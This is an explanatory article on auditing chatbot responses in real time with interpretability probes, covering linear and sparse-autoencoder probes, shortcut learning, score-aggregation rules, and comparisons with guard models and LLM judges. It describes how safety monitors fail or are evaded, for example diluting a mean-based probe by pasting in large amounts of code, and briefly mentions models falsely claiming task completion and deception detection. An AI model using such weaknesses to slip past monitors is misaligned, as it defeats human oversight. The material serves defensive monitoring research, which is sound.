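# Using interpretability to audit language model responses in real time

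## What it takes to judge one response as it is written

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT use these models to answer a user's message, writing the reply one small piece at a time. Most replies are harmless, but companies run automatic checks alongside their chatbots to catch the ones that aren't. A live audit is a check completed on a single response while the model is still writing it, or at least before anyone acts on it.

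Most such checks read the conversation as text. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what goes on inside a model, offers another source of evidence in the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Whether those numbers can support a live audit depends on what they are, what the audit has to judge, and how well text-based checks already work.

### From prompt to response

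A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a second step then transforms each token's list separately. As *Understanding LLMs* explains, the model converts the last layer's output into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

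The lists of numbers at each layer are the model's activations. If each list holds *d* numbers, a reply of *n* tokens from a model with *L* layers produces *n × L × d* numbers. With invented but plausible values (300 tokens, 60 layers, 5,000 numbers per list), that is 90 million numbers for one reply. Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GateWatch* that few of these numbers mean anything to a person individually. Every internal method therefore needs a further step to turn activations into a judgement.

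*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes two phases in how a model responds. In "prefill", the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In "decode", it writes the reply one token per pass, and each token depends on the ones before. A monitor that follows the reply therefore gets one new list per layer for each new token. At any point, it has data for only the text so far.

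Reading activations takes little extra compute because the model has to compute them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), an account of misuse monitoring at Google DeepMind, says that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect some property in the activations, adds only its own short calculation. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 small classifiers at once on a model server, which kept 97–98% of its normal throughput.

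Only whoever runs the model gets this saving. Most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's activations and weights (its learned parameters), and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) observes that the most powerful models are often proprietary. An outside auditor could instead run the conversation through an open model and read that model's activations. But this takes a full extra pass, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) notes, and the activations come from a different model than the one that wrote the reply.

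Even the operator needs software that keeps track of which list belongs to which conversation, because production servers merge tokens from unrelated conversations into one batch, cut long prompts into chunks and spread one model over several processors. Goodfire solved this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, and can collect activations for 3 billion tokens overnight. The activations from one layer take up about 33 terabytes after compression, or roughly 11 kilobytes per token. A live monitor doesn't need that storage, because it can score each list and then discard it. But it has to work during the decode phase, which Goodfire skipped for this job because it could run finished text through prefill.

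### A verdict on one case

Before a company releases a model, it tests the model on many cases and estimates how often things go wrong. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rated its Mythos 5.1 model slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Findings like these help a company decide whether to release a model, but a user can't use them to determine whether the answer on her screen is one of the bad ones. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a live audit has to identify that answer, whereas an evaluation only has to estimate the rate.

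Averages can also hide instability in individual verdicts. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the number format and how many requests they handle together, so the activations for one conversation vary a little between runs. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes across three open models, each under one server configuration, and compared their verdicts case by case under other configurations. During generation, 2.8% of the verdicts flipped, mostly because the reply had changed. Where two runs produced the same tokens, only 0.12–0.15% of verdicts flipped, compared with 12.9% where the tokens diverged. A probe is therefore quite steady on a fixed text, but an auditor who reruns a conversation may be judging a reply that the user never saw.

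### Four things a judgement may be about

In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot that she has chronic kidney disease and asks for low-salt recipes. Twenty messages later, she writes that her back hurts and asks which painkiller to buy. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen at the ordinary dose. Doctors generally advise people with kidney disease against ibuprofen because it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys.

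Her request is harmless, and a monitor that looks only at requests would be right to let it through. Several deployed safeguards check requests. Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send to Gemini, Google's model, and looked for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also has classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and when one flags a request, a different model answers, according to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. These checks look for users with bad intentions, which she doesn't have.

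The ibuprofen reply is ordinary advice that would suit most adults, but a pharmacist who had read the twenty earlier messages would spot a mistake in it at once. A monitor can miss the mistake because it is given too little of the conversation or because it isn't instructed to look for such mistakes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model, which is a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Its eight categories of harmful response include violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal data and copyright violation, but not mistaken medical advice. A guard that applied this policy perfectly would probably still pass the ibuprofen reply.

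When the model writes "ibuprofen", its activations may still carry the information that this user has kidney disease, or that information may have faded over twenty messages. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the fault, but the advice is equally bad for the user either way. A probe may also find no trace of anything like harmful intent, since the model is producing what looks like routine help.

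Finally, the consequence for the user depends on how far her disease has advanced, what else she takes, how long she uses the drug and whether she buys it at all. None of this happens inside the computer, and an auditor can only estimate it at the time of the reply. Researchers mostly substitute labels that people or other models attach to text. The Qwen team, for instance, had several of its own models vote on the safety of unlabelled examples and checked the method against a small set that humans had annotated. When a study reports that a monitor detects unsafe responses, "unsafe" usually means that the text received such a label, and rarely that anyone came to harm.

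### Measurable, explainable, actionable

A live audit is measurable if its error rates are known at a stated threshold. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. The two rates to measure are the share of unsafe cases the monitor catches and the share of safe cases it flags by mistake. Either rate can change on new responses, even if the threshold stays the same. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of responses, aiming to flag 5% of the safe ones, and then tested the monitors on new ones. One probe flagged 19.0% of the safe responses, while Qwen3Guard, which reads the text, flagged 5.6%. The rates are also known only for the kinds of harm tested, so a monitor that catches nearly every request for a weapon may still miss advice to take an unsuitable painkiller.

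An audit is explainable if it gives reasons that someone can check. A score of 0.93 gives a reader nothing to check. A more useful audit might report that the reply recommends ibuprofen, that the user reported kidney disease in her first message, and that the two conflict. Anyone can verify the first two claims in the transcript, and a pharmacist can verify the third. Spanioli and David try to make reasons checkable in a different way, by using classifiers so small that a person can read the whole rule. On average, a rule combines 3.8 named features of the model's activations using 3.5 logical operations such as "and" or "not".

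The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the alarm. Orgad and colleagues treat this problem separately from whether people can understand the explanation, and they note that an explanation may describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person who receives it. The ibuprofen note could have the opposite fault, because it would be clear and medically correct even if the alarm had gone off for an unrelated reason.

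The third demand is that the audit be actionable. Orgad and colleagues define actions as decisions that people make because of an insight into a model and would not have made otherwise. In a live audit, these decisions must also meet a deadline, and software will often make them. For example, Anthropic runs a classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai, and when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, a banner points the user to human support.

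Another Anthropic system makes a useful check, but too late to stop a response. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude has since June 2026 written a short safety assessment of many conversations immediately after responding. The assessment can include the type of harm, its priority and the reason for the flag. Anthropic uses it for monitoring and offline review. It does not block anything, and the user never sees it, so the woman in the ibuprofen case would go to the pharmacy without a warning.

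How much time an audit has depends on what it needs to prevent. If the user must never see a harmful sentence, the check has to finish before the sentence appears. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one such system, in which a guard checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and the screen shows only sentences that have passed. The audit has more time in the painkiller case, because a correction that arrives ten seconds after the reply would still come well before the user takes the first tablet.

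### What text-based checks already offer

Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another, and they ask for comparisons with ordinary tools that don't need access to a model's internals. For live audits, those tools are guard models, general language models that act as judges, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

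Guard models are the most specialised of these. The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. One version reads a whole exchange and writes a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) with a category of harm. Another scores each token as the reply grows. Many older guards cannot do this, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and ShieldGemma among them.

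A guard's measured performance depends heavily on the test. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases a guard finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scores 89.8 out of 100 on responses from XSTest and 45.2 on those from SafeRLHF. This may be partly because guards and test sets use different definitions of harm. The Qwen team raises this problem and tries to ease it with a "controversial" label for cases that an operator can count as unsafe or safe, depending on how strict the service needs to be.

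Guan and colleagues compared guards and probes on the same responses from the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Qwen3Guard reached 0.996 and the best probe 0.982. The guard needed about 760,000 times as much added computation as another probe, which reached 0.971. On this evidence, an operator with enough computing power to run a good guard would lose a little accuracy by switching to a probe, and the reason to switch would be to save computation.

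A general language model can also serve as judge if the operator gives it the conversation and an instruction to assess it. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini models this way and found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a fraction of the computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes beat general models at spotting harmful user prompts, but it calls those experiments preliminary, and the judges included GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Claude's self-assessment also uses a general model as judge, in this case the one that wrote the reply. According to Anthropic figures reported by Business Today, Fable 5's self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a heavier classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another automatic system, which may itself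 be wrong.

For the ibuprofen case, a general judge looks like the strongest alternative to internal methods. It can draw on broad medical knowledge, and the operator can ask it whether any advice in the reply conflicts with something the user said earlier. A probe would need training examples of that kind of conflict, and a guard would need a new category.

The remaining option is to read the model's written reasoning, which a guard or a judge can check like any other text. To test guards on reasoning, the Qwen team had reasoning models respond to prompts from an existing safety benchmark, and people then labelled the reasoning and the answers. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 59.3 on this set, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 84.0 in its strict setting. The test covers harmful content in the reasoning but does not establish whether the reasoning accounts for the answer. If the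 model in the painkiller case wrote that the user has kidney disease and then recommended ibuprofen, a reader would catch the contradiction. If the reasoning never mentioned her kidneys, the reader could suspect that the model had lost track of them but could not be sure, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

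## Reading a safety signal from a model's activations

When a model's written reasoning leaves something out, a probe may still detect it in the activations. Kramár and colleagues recount that researchers first built probes in 2016 to learn what information each layer of a network holds, and later turned them into safety monitors. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in a list of activations by a fixed weight and add up the results.

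### Making a linear probe

To make a probe, a developer collects conversations with a label of 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A training program then finds a list of weights, *w*, with one weight for each number in the activation list *x*, and one further number, the bias *b*. The score of a new token is

score = sigmoid(*w·x* + *b*)

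Here *w·x* is the sum of each weight times its matching activation, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and larger totals give scores closer to 1.

Training can start with every weight at zero. The program scores an example and subtracts the score from the label to get the error. It then adds a small multiple of error × *x* to the weights, and the same multiple of the error to the bias. Over many rounds, the scores move towards the labels. The language model itself does not change. Because a label usually covers a whole conversation while each token has its own activations, the developer needs a rule for combining the activations, such as averaging them.

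Each list of activations from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, contains 8,192 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number rises when a text gives dangerous advice, the second rises when the topic is medicine, and the third is unrelated to both. Real activations rarely divide up so neatly. The training set contains dangerous medical advice, with activations (1, 1, 0.5) and label 1, and harmless cooking tips, with activations (0, 0, 0.5) and label 0.

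At the start both examples score 0.5, so the errors are +0.5 and −0.5. With a step size of 1, the first update adds 0.5 × (1, 1, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0, 0, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the weights. The first two weights grow by the same amount, and they will do so in every later round, because the first two activations are equal in every training example. Training might stop at *w* = (2.5, 2.5, −1) and *b* = −2, which gives these scores:

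| Text | Activations *x* | *w·x* + *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice (training, unsafe) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 + 2.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Harmless cooking tips (training, safe) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 + 0 − 0.5 − 2 = −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Dangerous wiring advice (new) | (1, 0, 0.5) | 2.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 2 = 0 | 0.50 |
| Sound medical advice (new) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 + 2.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 0 | 0.50 |

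The probe classifies both training examples correctly, but it gives dangerous wiring advice and sound medical advice the same score. It has learned a shortcut, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the one the developer wanted. Adding sound medical advice labeled "safe" to the training data would help, because the errors on those examples would lower the second weight.

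### How shortcuts get in

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found shortcuts of this sort in real probes for malicious requests. Following earlier studies, they trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of unseen prompts from the same collections, but many failed on other collections. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on its own collections but recognised only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set. Its malicious training prompts came from a collection of questions, while its harmless ones, like most of HarmBench, were largely commands, so the probe may have learned to classify questions as malicious.

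Wang and colleagues tested this idea about phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of these harmless rewrites from one collection. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe flagged only 4%. Individual words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

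A developer can reduce the problem by making safe and unsafe examples alike in everything except safety, but real unsafe examples are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using as few as one to ten spam emails. Their best probes improved by an average of 0.045 AUROC when they used 1,750 normal emails instead of only as many normal emails as spam. Doubling the spam examples with emails written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes were learning GPT-4o mini's style.

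A detector can also rely on a shortcut as small as a single character. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A detector that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82.

A probe can also learn shortcuts from its labels, because it picks up the habits and mistakes of whoever supplied them. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models recheck 1,000 sentences from a well-known grammar dataset, and the majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. In a safety dataset, if a labeller marks every mention of suicide as unsafe, the probe learns to react to the topic, even when the chatbot responds well.

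Researchers choose the layer largely by trial and error. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared layers of Llama-3.3-70B and found that accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80, then slowly fell. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 50 of the same model to detect dishonesty. Activations in the earliest layers mostly reflect individual words, so a probe there can detect little besides vocabulary. Choosing the layer with the best score on the training data doesn't prevent a probe from relying on shortcuts, since a layer that clearly represents the shortcut will also score well.

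### A test on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted a probe that would work on text unlike its training data. They defined a conversation as high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A high-stakes conversation doesn't necessarily contain an unsafe response. The conversation about back pain and kidney disease is high-stakes whether the chatbot recommends ibuprofen or sends the user to a pharmacist.

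GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that shared a subject and a type of user. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation in a matching tone, length and language. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that relied too heavily on telltale words such as "emergency" or "trivial", but the vocabulary still differed enough that a classifier that only counted words got 88.9% of the training data right.

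The six test sets came from other sources and contained harmful requests, tool use by AI agents, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each case from 1 to 10, and the team discarded those with middling scores. When the researchers rated samples themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. Discarding the middling cases probably made the test easier than live traffic, where a monitor has to score those cases too.

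The main probe read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic text. It did far better than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary. It still made some of the mistakes that Wang and colleagues describe. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Calling money laundering "responsible" could cause the opposite error.

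The probe's accuracy was similar to that of language model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B did better when the researchers simply asked it to judge the stakes, although the paper gives its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The gap is clearer at a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% of low-stakes conversations, where the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is accurate enough to be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user.

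In an online summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that further training the probe on 32 labelled examples from the target data raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Using 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models scored. They did not give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probe.

The probe's other advantage is that it needs six orders of magnitude less computation than comparable monitors, according to McKenzie and colleagues. It uses 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor uses about 16 billion. An auditor who has to run Llama-3.3-70B just to get activations for the probe loses this advantage, because running that model takes about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the smaller monitor.

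### When a weighted sum is not enough

A linear probe cannot make some safety judgements that depend on how two facts combine. Suppose one activation is 1 for an adult patient and 0 for a child, and another is 1 for an adult dose and 0 for a child's dose. The probe should raise an alarm, by giving a positive output, only when the patient and the dose do not match. With weights *w₁* and *w₂* and bias *b*, this requires *w₁* + *b* > 0 and *w₂* + *b* > 0 for the two mismatches, and *b* ≤ 0 and *w₁* + *w₂* + *b* ≤ 0 for the two matches. Adding the first two inequalities gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* > 0, and adding the last two gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* ≤ 0, so no weights and bias can satisfy all four.

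A non-linear probe can separate mismatches from matches. For example, the formula *x₁* + *x₂* − 2*x₁x₂* − 0.5 is positive for both mismatches and negative for both matches. The probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* also add products of activations, and an operator with spare computing power can include more of these products. Other non-linear probes use small neural networks or random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

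Linear probes often work well anyway because the language model may already have combined the facts. If some direction in its activations represents "this dose is wrong for this patient", a weighted sum can pick it up. A more flexible probe can also fit more complicated shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tried a random forest alongside a linear probe for detecting made-up answers, and found that such detectors generally fail to generalize to data unlike their training data.

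### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, converts a list of activations into a list of features before it reaches a probe. The SAE learns from ordinary, unlabelled text to represent each activation list with a few active features from a much larger set, and to rebuild the original list from them as closely as possible. One SAE for Llama 3.1 8B turns each list of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, almost all of them zero.

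An SAE probe is a classifier that takes these features as input. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes in the training data. If features match concepts better than raw activations do, a probe should need fewer examples and learn fewer shortcuts. People can also look at what activates each feature, which matters if an operator wants to use the features to explain an alarm.

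### Finding personal information at Rakuten

The best-known success for SAE probes comes from Rakuten, a Japanese technology and online retail company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that software can remove them before further processing. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs beside the main model for this purpose and so requires extra compute.

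Goodfire trained every probe on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, because training on real ones would have meant using the customer data that the system was supposed to protect. It then tested the probes on real messages, which had more varied formats and lengths and a different mix of personal information. The SAE probes found more of the personal information than the ordinary probes, whose performance fell more sharply between synthetic and real text. Probes that learned which tokens to give more weight came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

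Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, directly on the task. It matched the SAE probes when a detection had to mark exactly the right stretch of text, and beat them when a detection only had to cover half of it. Goodfire's main argument for probes over such a model is that an operator can later add detectors for other things with almost no extra compute. The SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the model itself, with an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the model was asked to find the information.

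Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the study's authors work for Goodfire and Rakuten, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company does report results unfavorable to its product, including that ordinary probes did better on English-only data. That exception may help explain the overall result. Llama 3.1 was not built to support Japanese, but Goodfire trained its SAE partly on Japanese text, so the SAE probes may have benefited from extra training that the ordinary probes did not have.

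### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Other comparisons mostly favour ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested on 113 datasets whether adding SAE probes to the methods a developer already uses would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no overall gain when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and an ordinary probe did better when some labels were wrong.

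The SAE probes' results depended heavily on which ordinary probes they were compared with. When every probe read only the last token, SAE probes outperformed the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes read all the tokens raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could do the same.

Goodfire's strongest claim is about unfamiliar text, where Kantamneni and colleagues also often found SAE probes worse. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. A developer could not have predicted this from a readable name like "mentions of living rooms", which doesn't show that the feature works much less well in French.

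*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting how AI agents use tools. Ordinary probes beat SAE probes on every measure for both models tested. The paper's main system still uses SAE probes because people can inspect the features.

The accuracy may be lost partly because an SAE does not rebuild activations perfectly. If *x̂* is the SAE's version of an activation list *x* and *e* is what it leaves out, then *x* = *x̂* + *e*, and a linear probe's total splits into *w·x̂* + *w·e*. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this split for one published probe and one SAE. The probe's margin, which reflects how far apart it placed its two classes, was 3.84. Of this, 1.00 came from the SAE's version and 2.84 from what it left out, so the SAE's version was missing about three-quarters of what the probe used. Other probes and SAEs may lose less.

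The Rakuten result may still be correct for its setting. Goodfire points out that the task involved labelling individual tokens, a large shift from synthetic to real text, and an SAE with fewer features than most. In Latent Space's interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, attributed the success largely to noisy data and said that probes on raw activations had done better in many of the company's other projects. For a new live audit, a probe on raw activations is the sensible starting point, and an SAE probe is worth using only if it does better in a test on real conversations.

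### What a score means

A high score means that the activations resemble those of training examples labeled "unsafe", as measured by the probe's weights. It doesn't measure the model's intentions, and it isn't automatically a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe consistently rated conversations as lower-stakes than GPT-4o did.

A probe may not detect what its name suggests. If a developer labels false answers "dishonest", the probe may learn to detect ordinary mistakes. To avoid this, Tyagi and Heimersheim first asked the model a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed. They then pressured it to agree with a wrong date, and used only the cases where it had answered the neutral question correctly. Their labels are closer to dishonesty, but a probe could still learn to detect the pressure in the prompt. McKenzie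 and colleagues found a related problem when they compared their high-stakes labels with deceptive behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B. Higher stakes were associated with more deception in some datasets and less in another, and showed no clear relationship with it in others.

To train a probe to catch the ibuprofen mistake, a developer could write pairs of conversations in which the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, once to a user who has mentioned kidney disease and once to a user who has mentioned a harmless condition. She would also need conversations in which a user with kidney disease gets suitable advice. Otherwise, the probe could score well in training just by detecting mentions of kidney disease, and it would then flag good replies to users who have it.

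## Turning token scores into a verdict during generation

A probe trained on such conversations scores each token of a new reply. A 300-token reply gets 300 scores, but the operator needs a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. The rule that combines the scores can matter as much as the probe, because the same scores may trigger an alarm under one rule but not under another.

The simplest rule uses only the last token. Because attention carries information forward, the last token's activations could in principle reflect the whole text. *Before the Last Token* tested this rule on three models with probes that read only the end of each prompt. The probes caught most plainly harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some of the evidence they missed was in the activations of earlier tokens.

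### Five rules for combining scores

The mean counts every token's score equally. An exponential moving average takes the scores in order and moves part of the way towards each one. Kramár and colleagues move it halfway each time and use the highest value it reaches.

Attention weighting takes a mean of the token scores in which some tokens count more than others. Token *t* counts in proportion to *aₜ* = exp(*q·xₜ*), where *xₜ* is its list of activations and *q* is a second list of weights learned in training. The maximum keeps only the highest score. The maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced, averages the scores in every run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

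Two invented replies of 1,000 tokens show how the rules differ. In one, tokens 501 to 520 contain a dangerous instruction and score 0.9, while the others score 0.05. The other is harmless, but a single alarming word scores 0.9. For attention weighting, suppose a token scoring 0.9 counts 50 times as much as each lower-scoring token.

| Rule | Formula | 20 unsafe tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
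| Mean | (*s₁* + … + *sₙ*) / *n* | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Exponential moving average | highest *eₜ*, where *eₜ* = 0.5*sₜ* + 0.5*eₜ₋₁* and *e₀* = 0 | 0.900 | 0.475 |
| Attention weighting | (*a₁s₁* + … + *aₙsₙ*) / (*a₁* + … + *aₙ*) | 0.479 | 0.091 |
| Maximum | highest *sₜ* | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest (*sₜ₋₉* + … + *sₜ*) / 10 | 0.900 | 0.135 |

The mean for the dangerous reply is (20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.067. A reply with no unsafe tokens would get 0.05, and harmless replies probably differ from one another by more than 0.017. The maximum gives the same verdict to the dangerous reply and the harmless reply with one stray high score. The rolling mean separates these two replies best because it averages the stray score with nine low ones.

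A rolling mean dilutes high scores that span fewer tokens than its window. If the three tokens of "ibuprofen" each score 0.9 and the tokens around them score 0.05, the highest ten-token mean is 0.305. An operator would need a shorter window to catch a wrong drug name than to catch a paragraph of instructions.

### Longer texts and false alarms

When the verdict depends on the maximum token score, every additional token adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* harmless tokens crosses it is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 3% for 300 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. To keep false alarms at 1% for texts of 10,000 tokens, the operator would need a threshold that only one harmless token in a million crosses, but this stricter threshold would miss more harmful tokens.

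Neighbouring tokens usually deal with the same topic, so their scores are not independent, and false alarms increase more slowly than this formula predicts. They still increase, because an additional token can raise the maximum score but never lower it.

The mean has the opposite problem, because long texts dilute the effect of a few unsafe tokens. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the 20 unsafe tokens from the example would raise the mean from 0.05 to 0.05002. Attention weighting only delays this dilution. With the weights assumed above, the weighted score falls from 0.479 for 1,000 tokens to 0.058 for 100,000.

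### A test on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues encountered both problems when they built probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that asked for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. The study covered only prompts, so its error rates don't apply to a live audit of responses, but a long response can pose the same problem of a few unsafe tokens among many safe ones.

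The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several messages. The team left out long prompts because their activations take up so much memory. It chose each probe's threshold and the best of 100 training runs using a validation set of separate short prompts. The test set added long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into stories. No prompt appeared in more than one set, and the sets also differed in content. For instance, the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, a topic absent from those in the validation set.

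The team made long prompts by combining a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The paper reports 1,718 long attacks in the test set in one place, but states elsewhere that only 436 remained after the team removed those that overlapped with the training data.

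The team scored each monitor by a weighted error, Σ(*wᵢ* × *errorᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks has a weight of 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless security questions has a weight of 2. Attacks are rare, so even a small false alarm rate on ordinary prompts would affect many more people than the number of attackers the monitor catches.

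| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
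| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The two linear probes show the effect of the rule most clearly, because Kramár and colleagues train both in the same way and change only how they combine the scores afterwards. With the mean, the linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks. With the exponential moving average, it missed 1.73% but flagged 13.55% of long ordinary prompts. The probe with 20 maxima missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of long ordinary prompts, compared with about 1% of short ones.

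The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Although it was trained on short prompts alone, it missed only 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long ordinary prompts. This rule may not fully explain the results, since the probe also contains a small neural network that the linear probes lack. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

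A probe can have a low weighted error and still have a serious gap. The linear probe with the mean has a weighted error of only 6.18%, but an attacker could get past it almost every time by pasting in a large amount of code. No single rule did best on every kind of prompt. The linear probe with the exponential moving average missed 5.41% of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe. But it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11.48% for the selected probe.

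### Stopping a response midway

*Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) uses a probe to monitor responses while a model is writing them. The main probe is a small neural network that reads layer 21 of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It learned to reproduce labels from Qwen3Guard, which classified whole responses as safe or unsafe. Because these labels do not show where the unsafe part is, training gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores highest.

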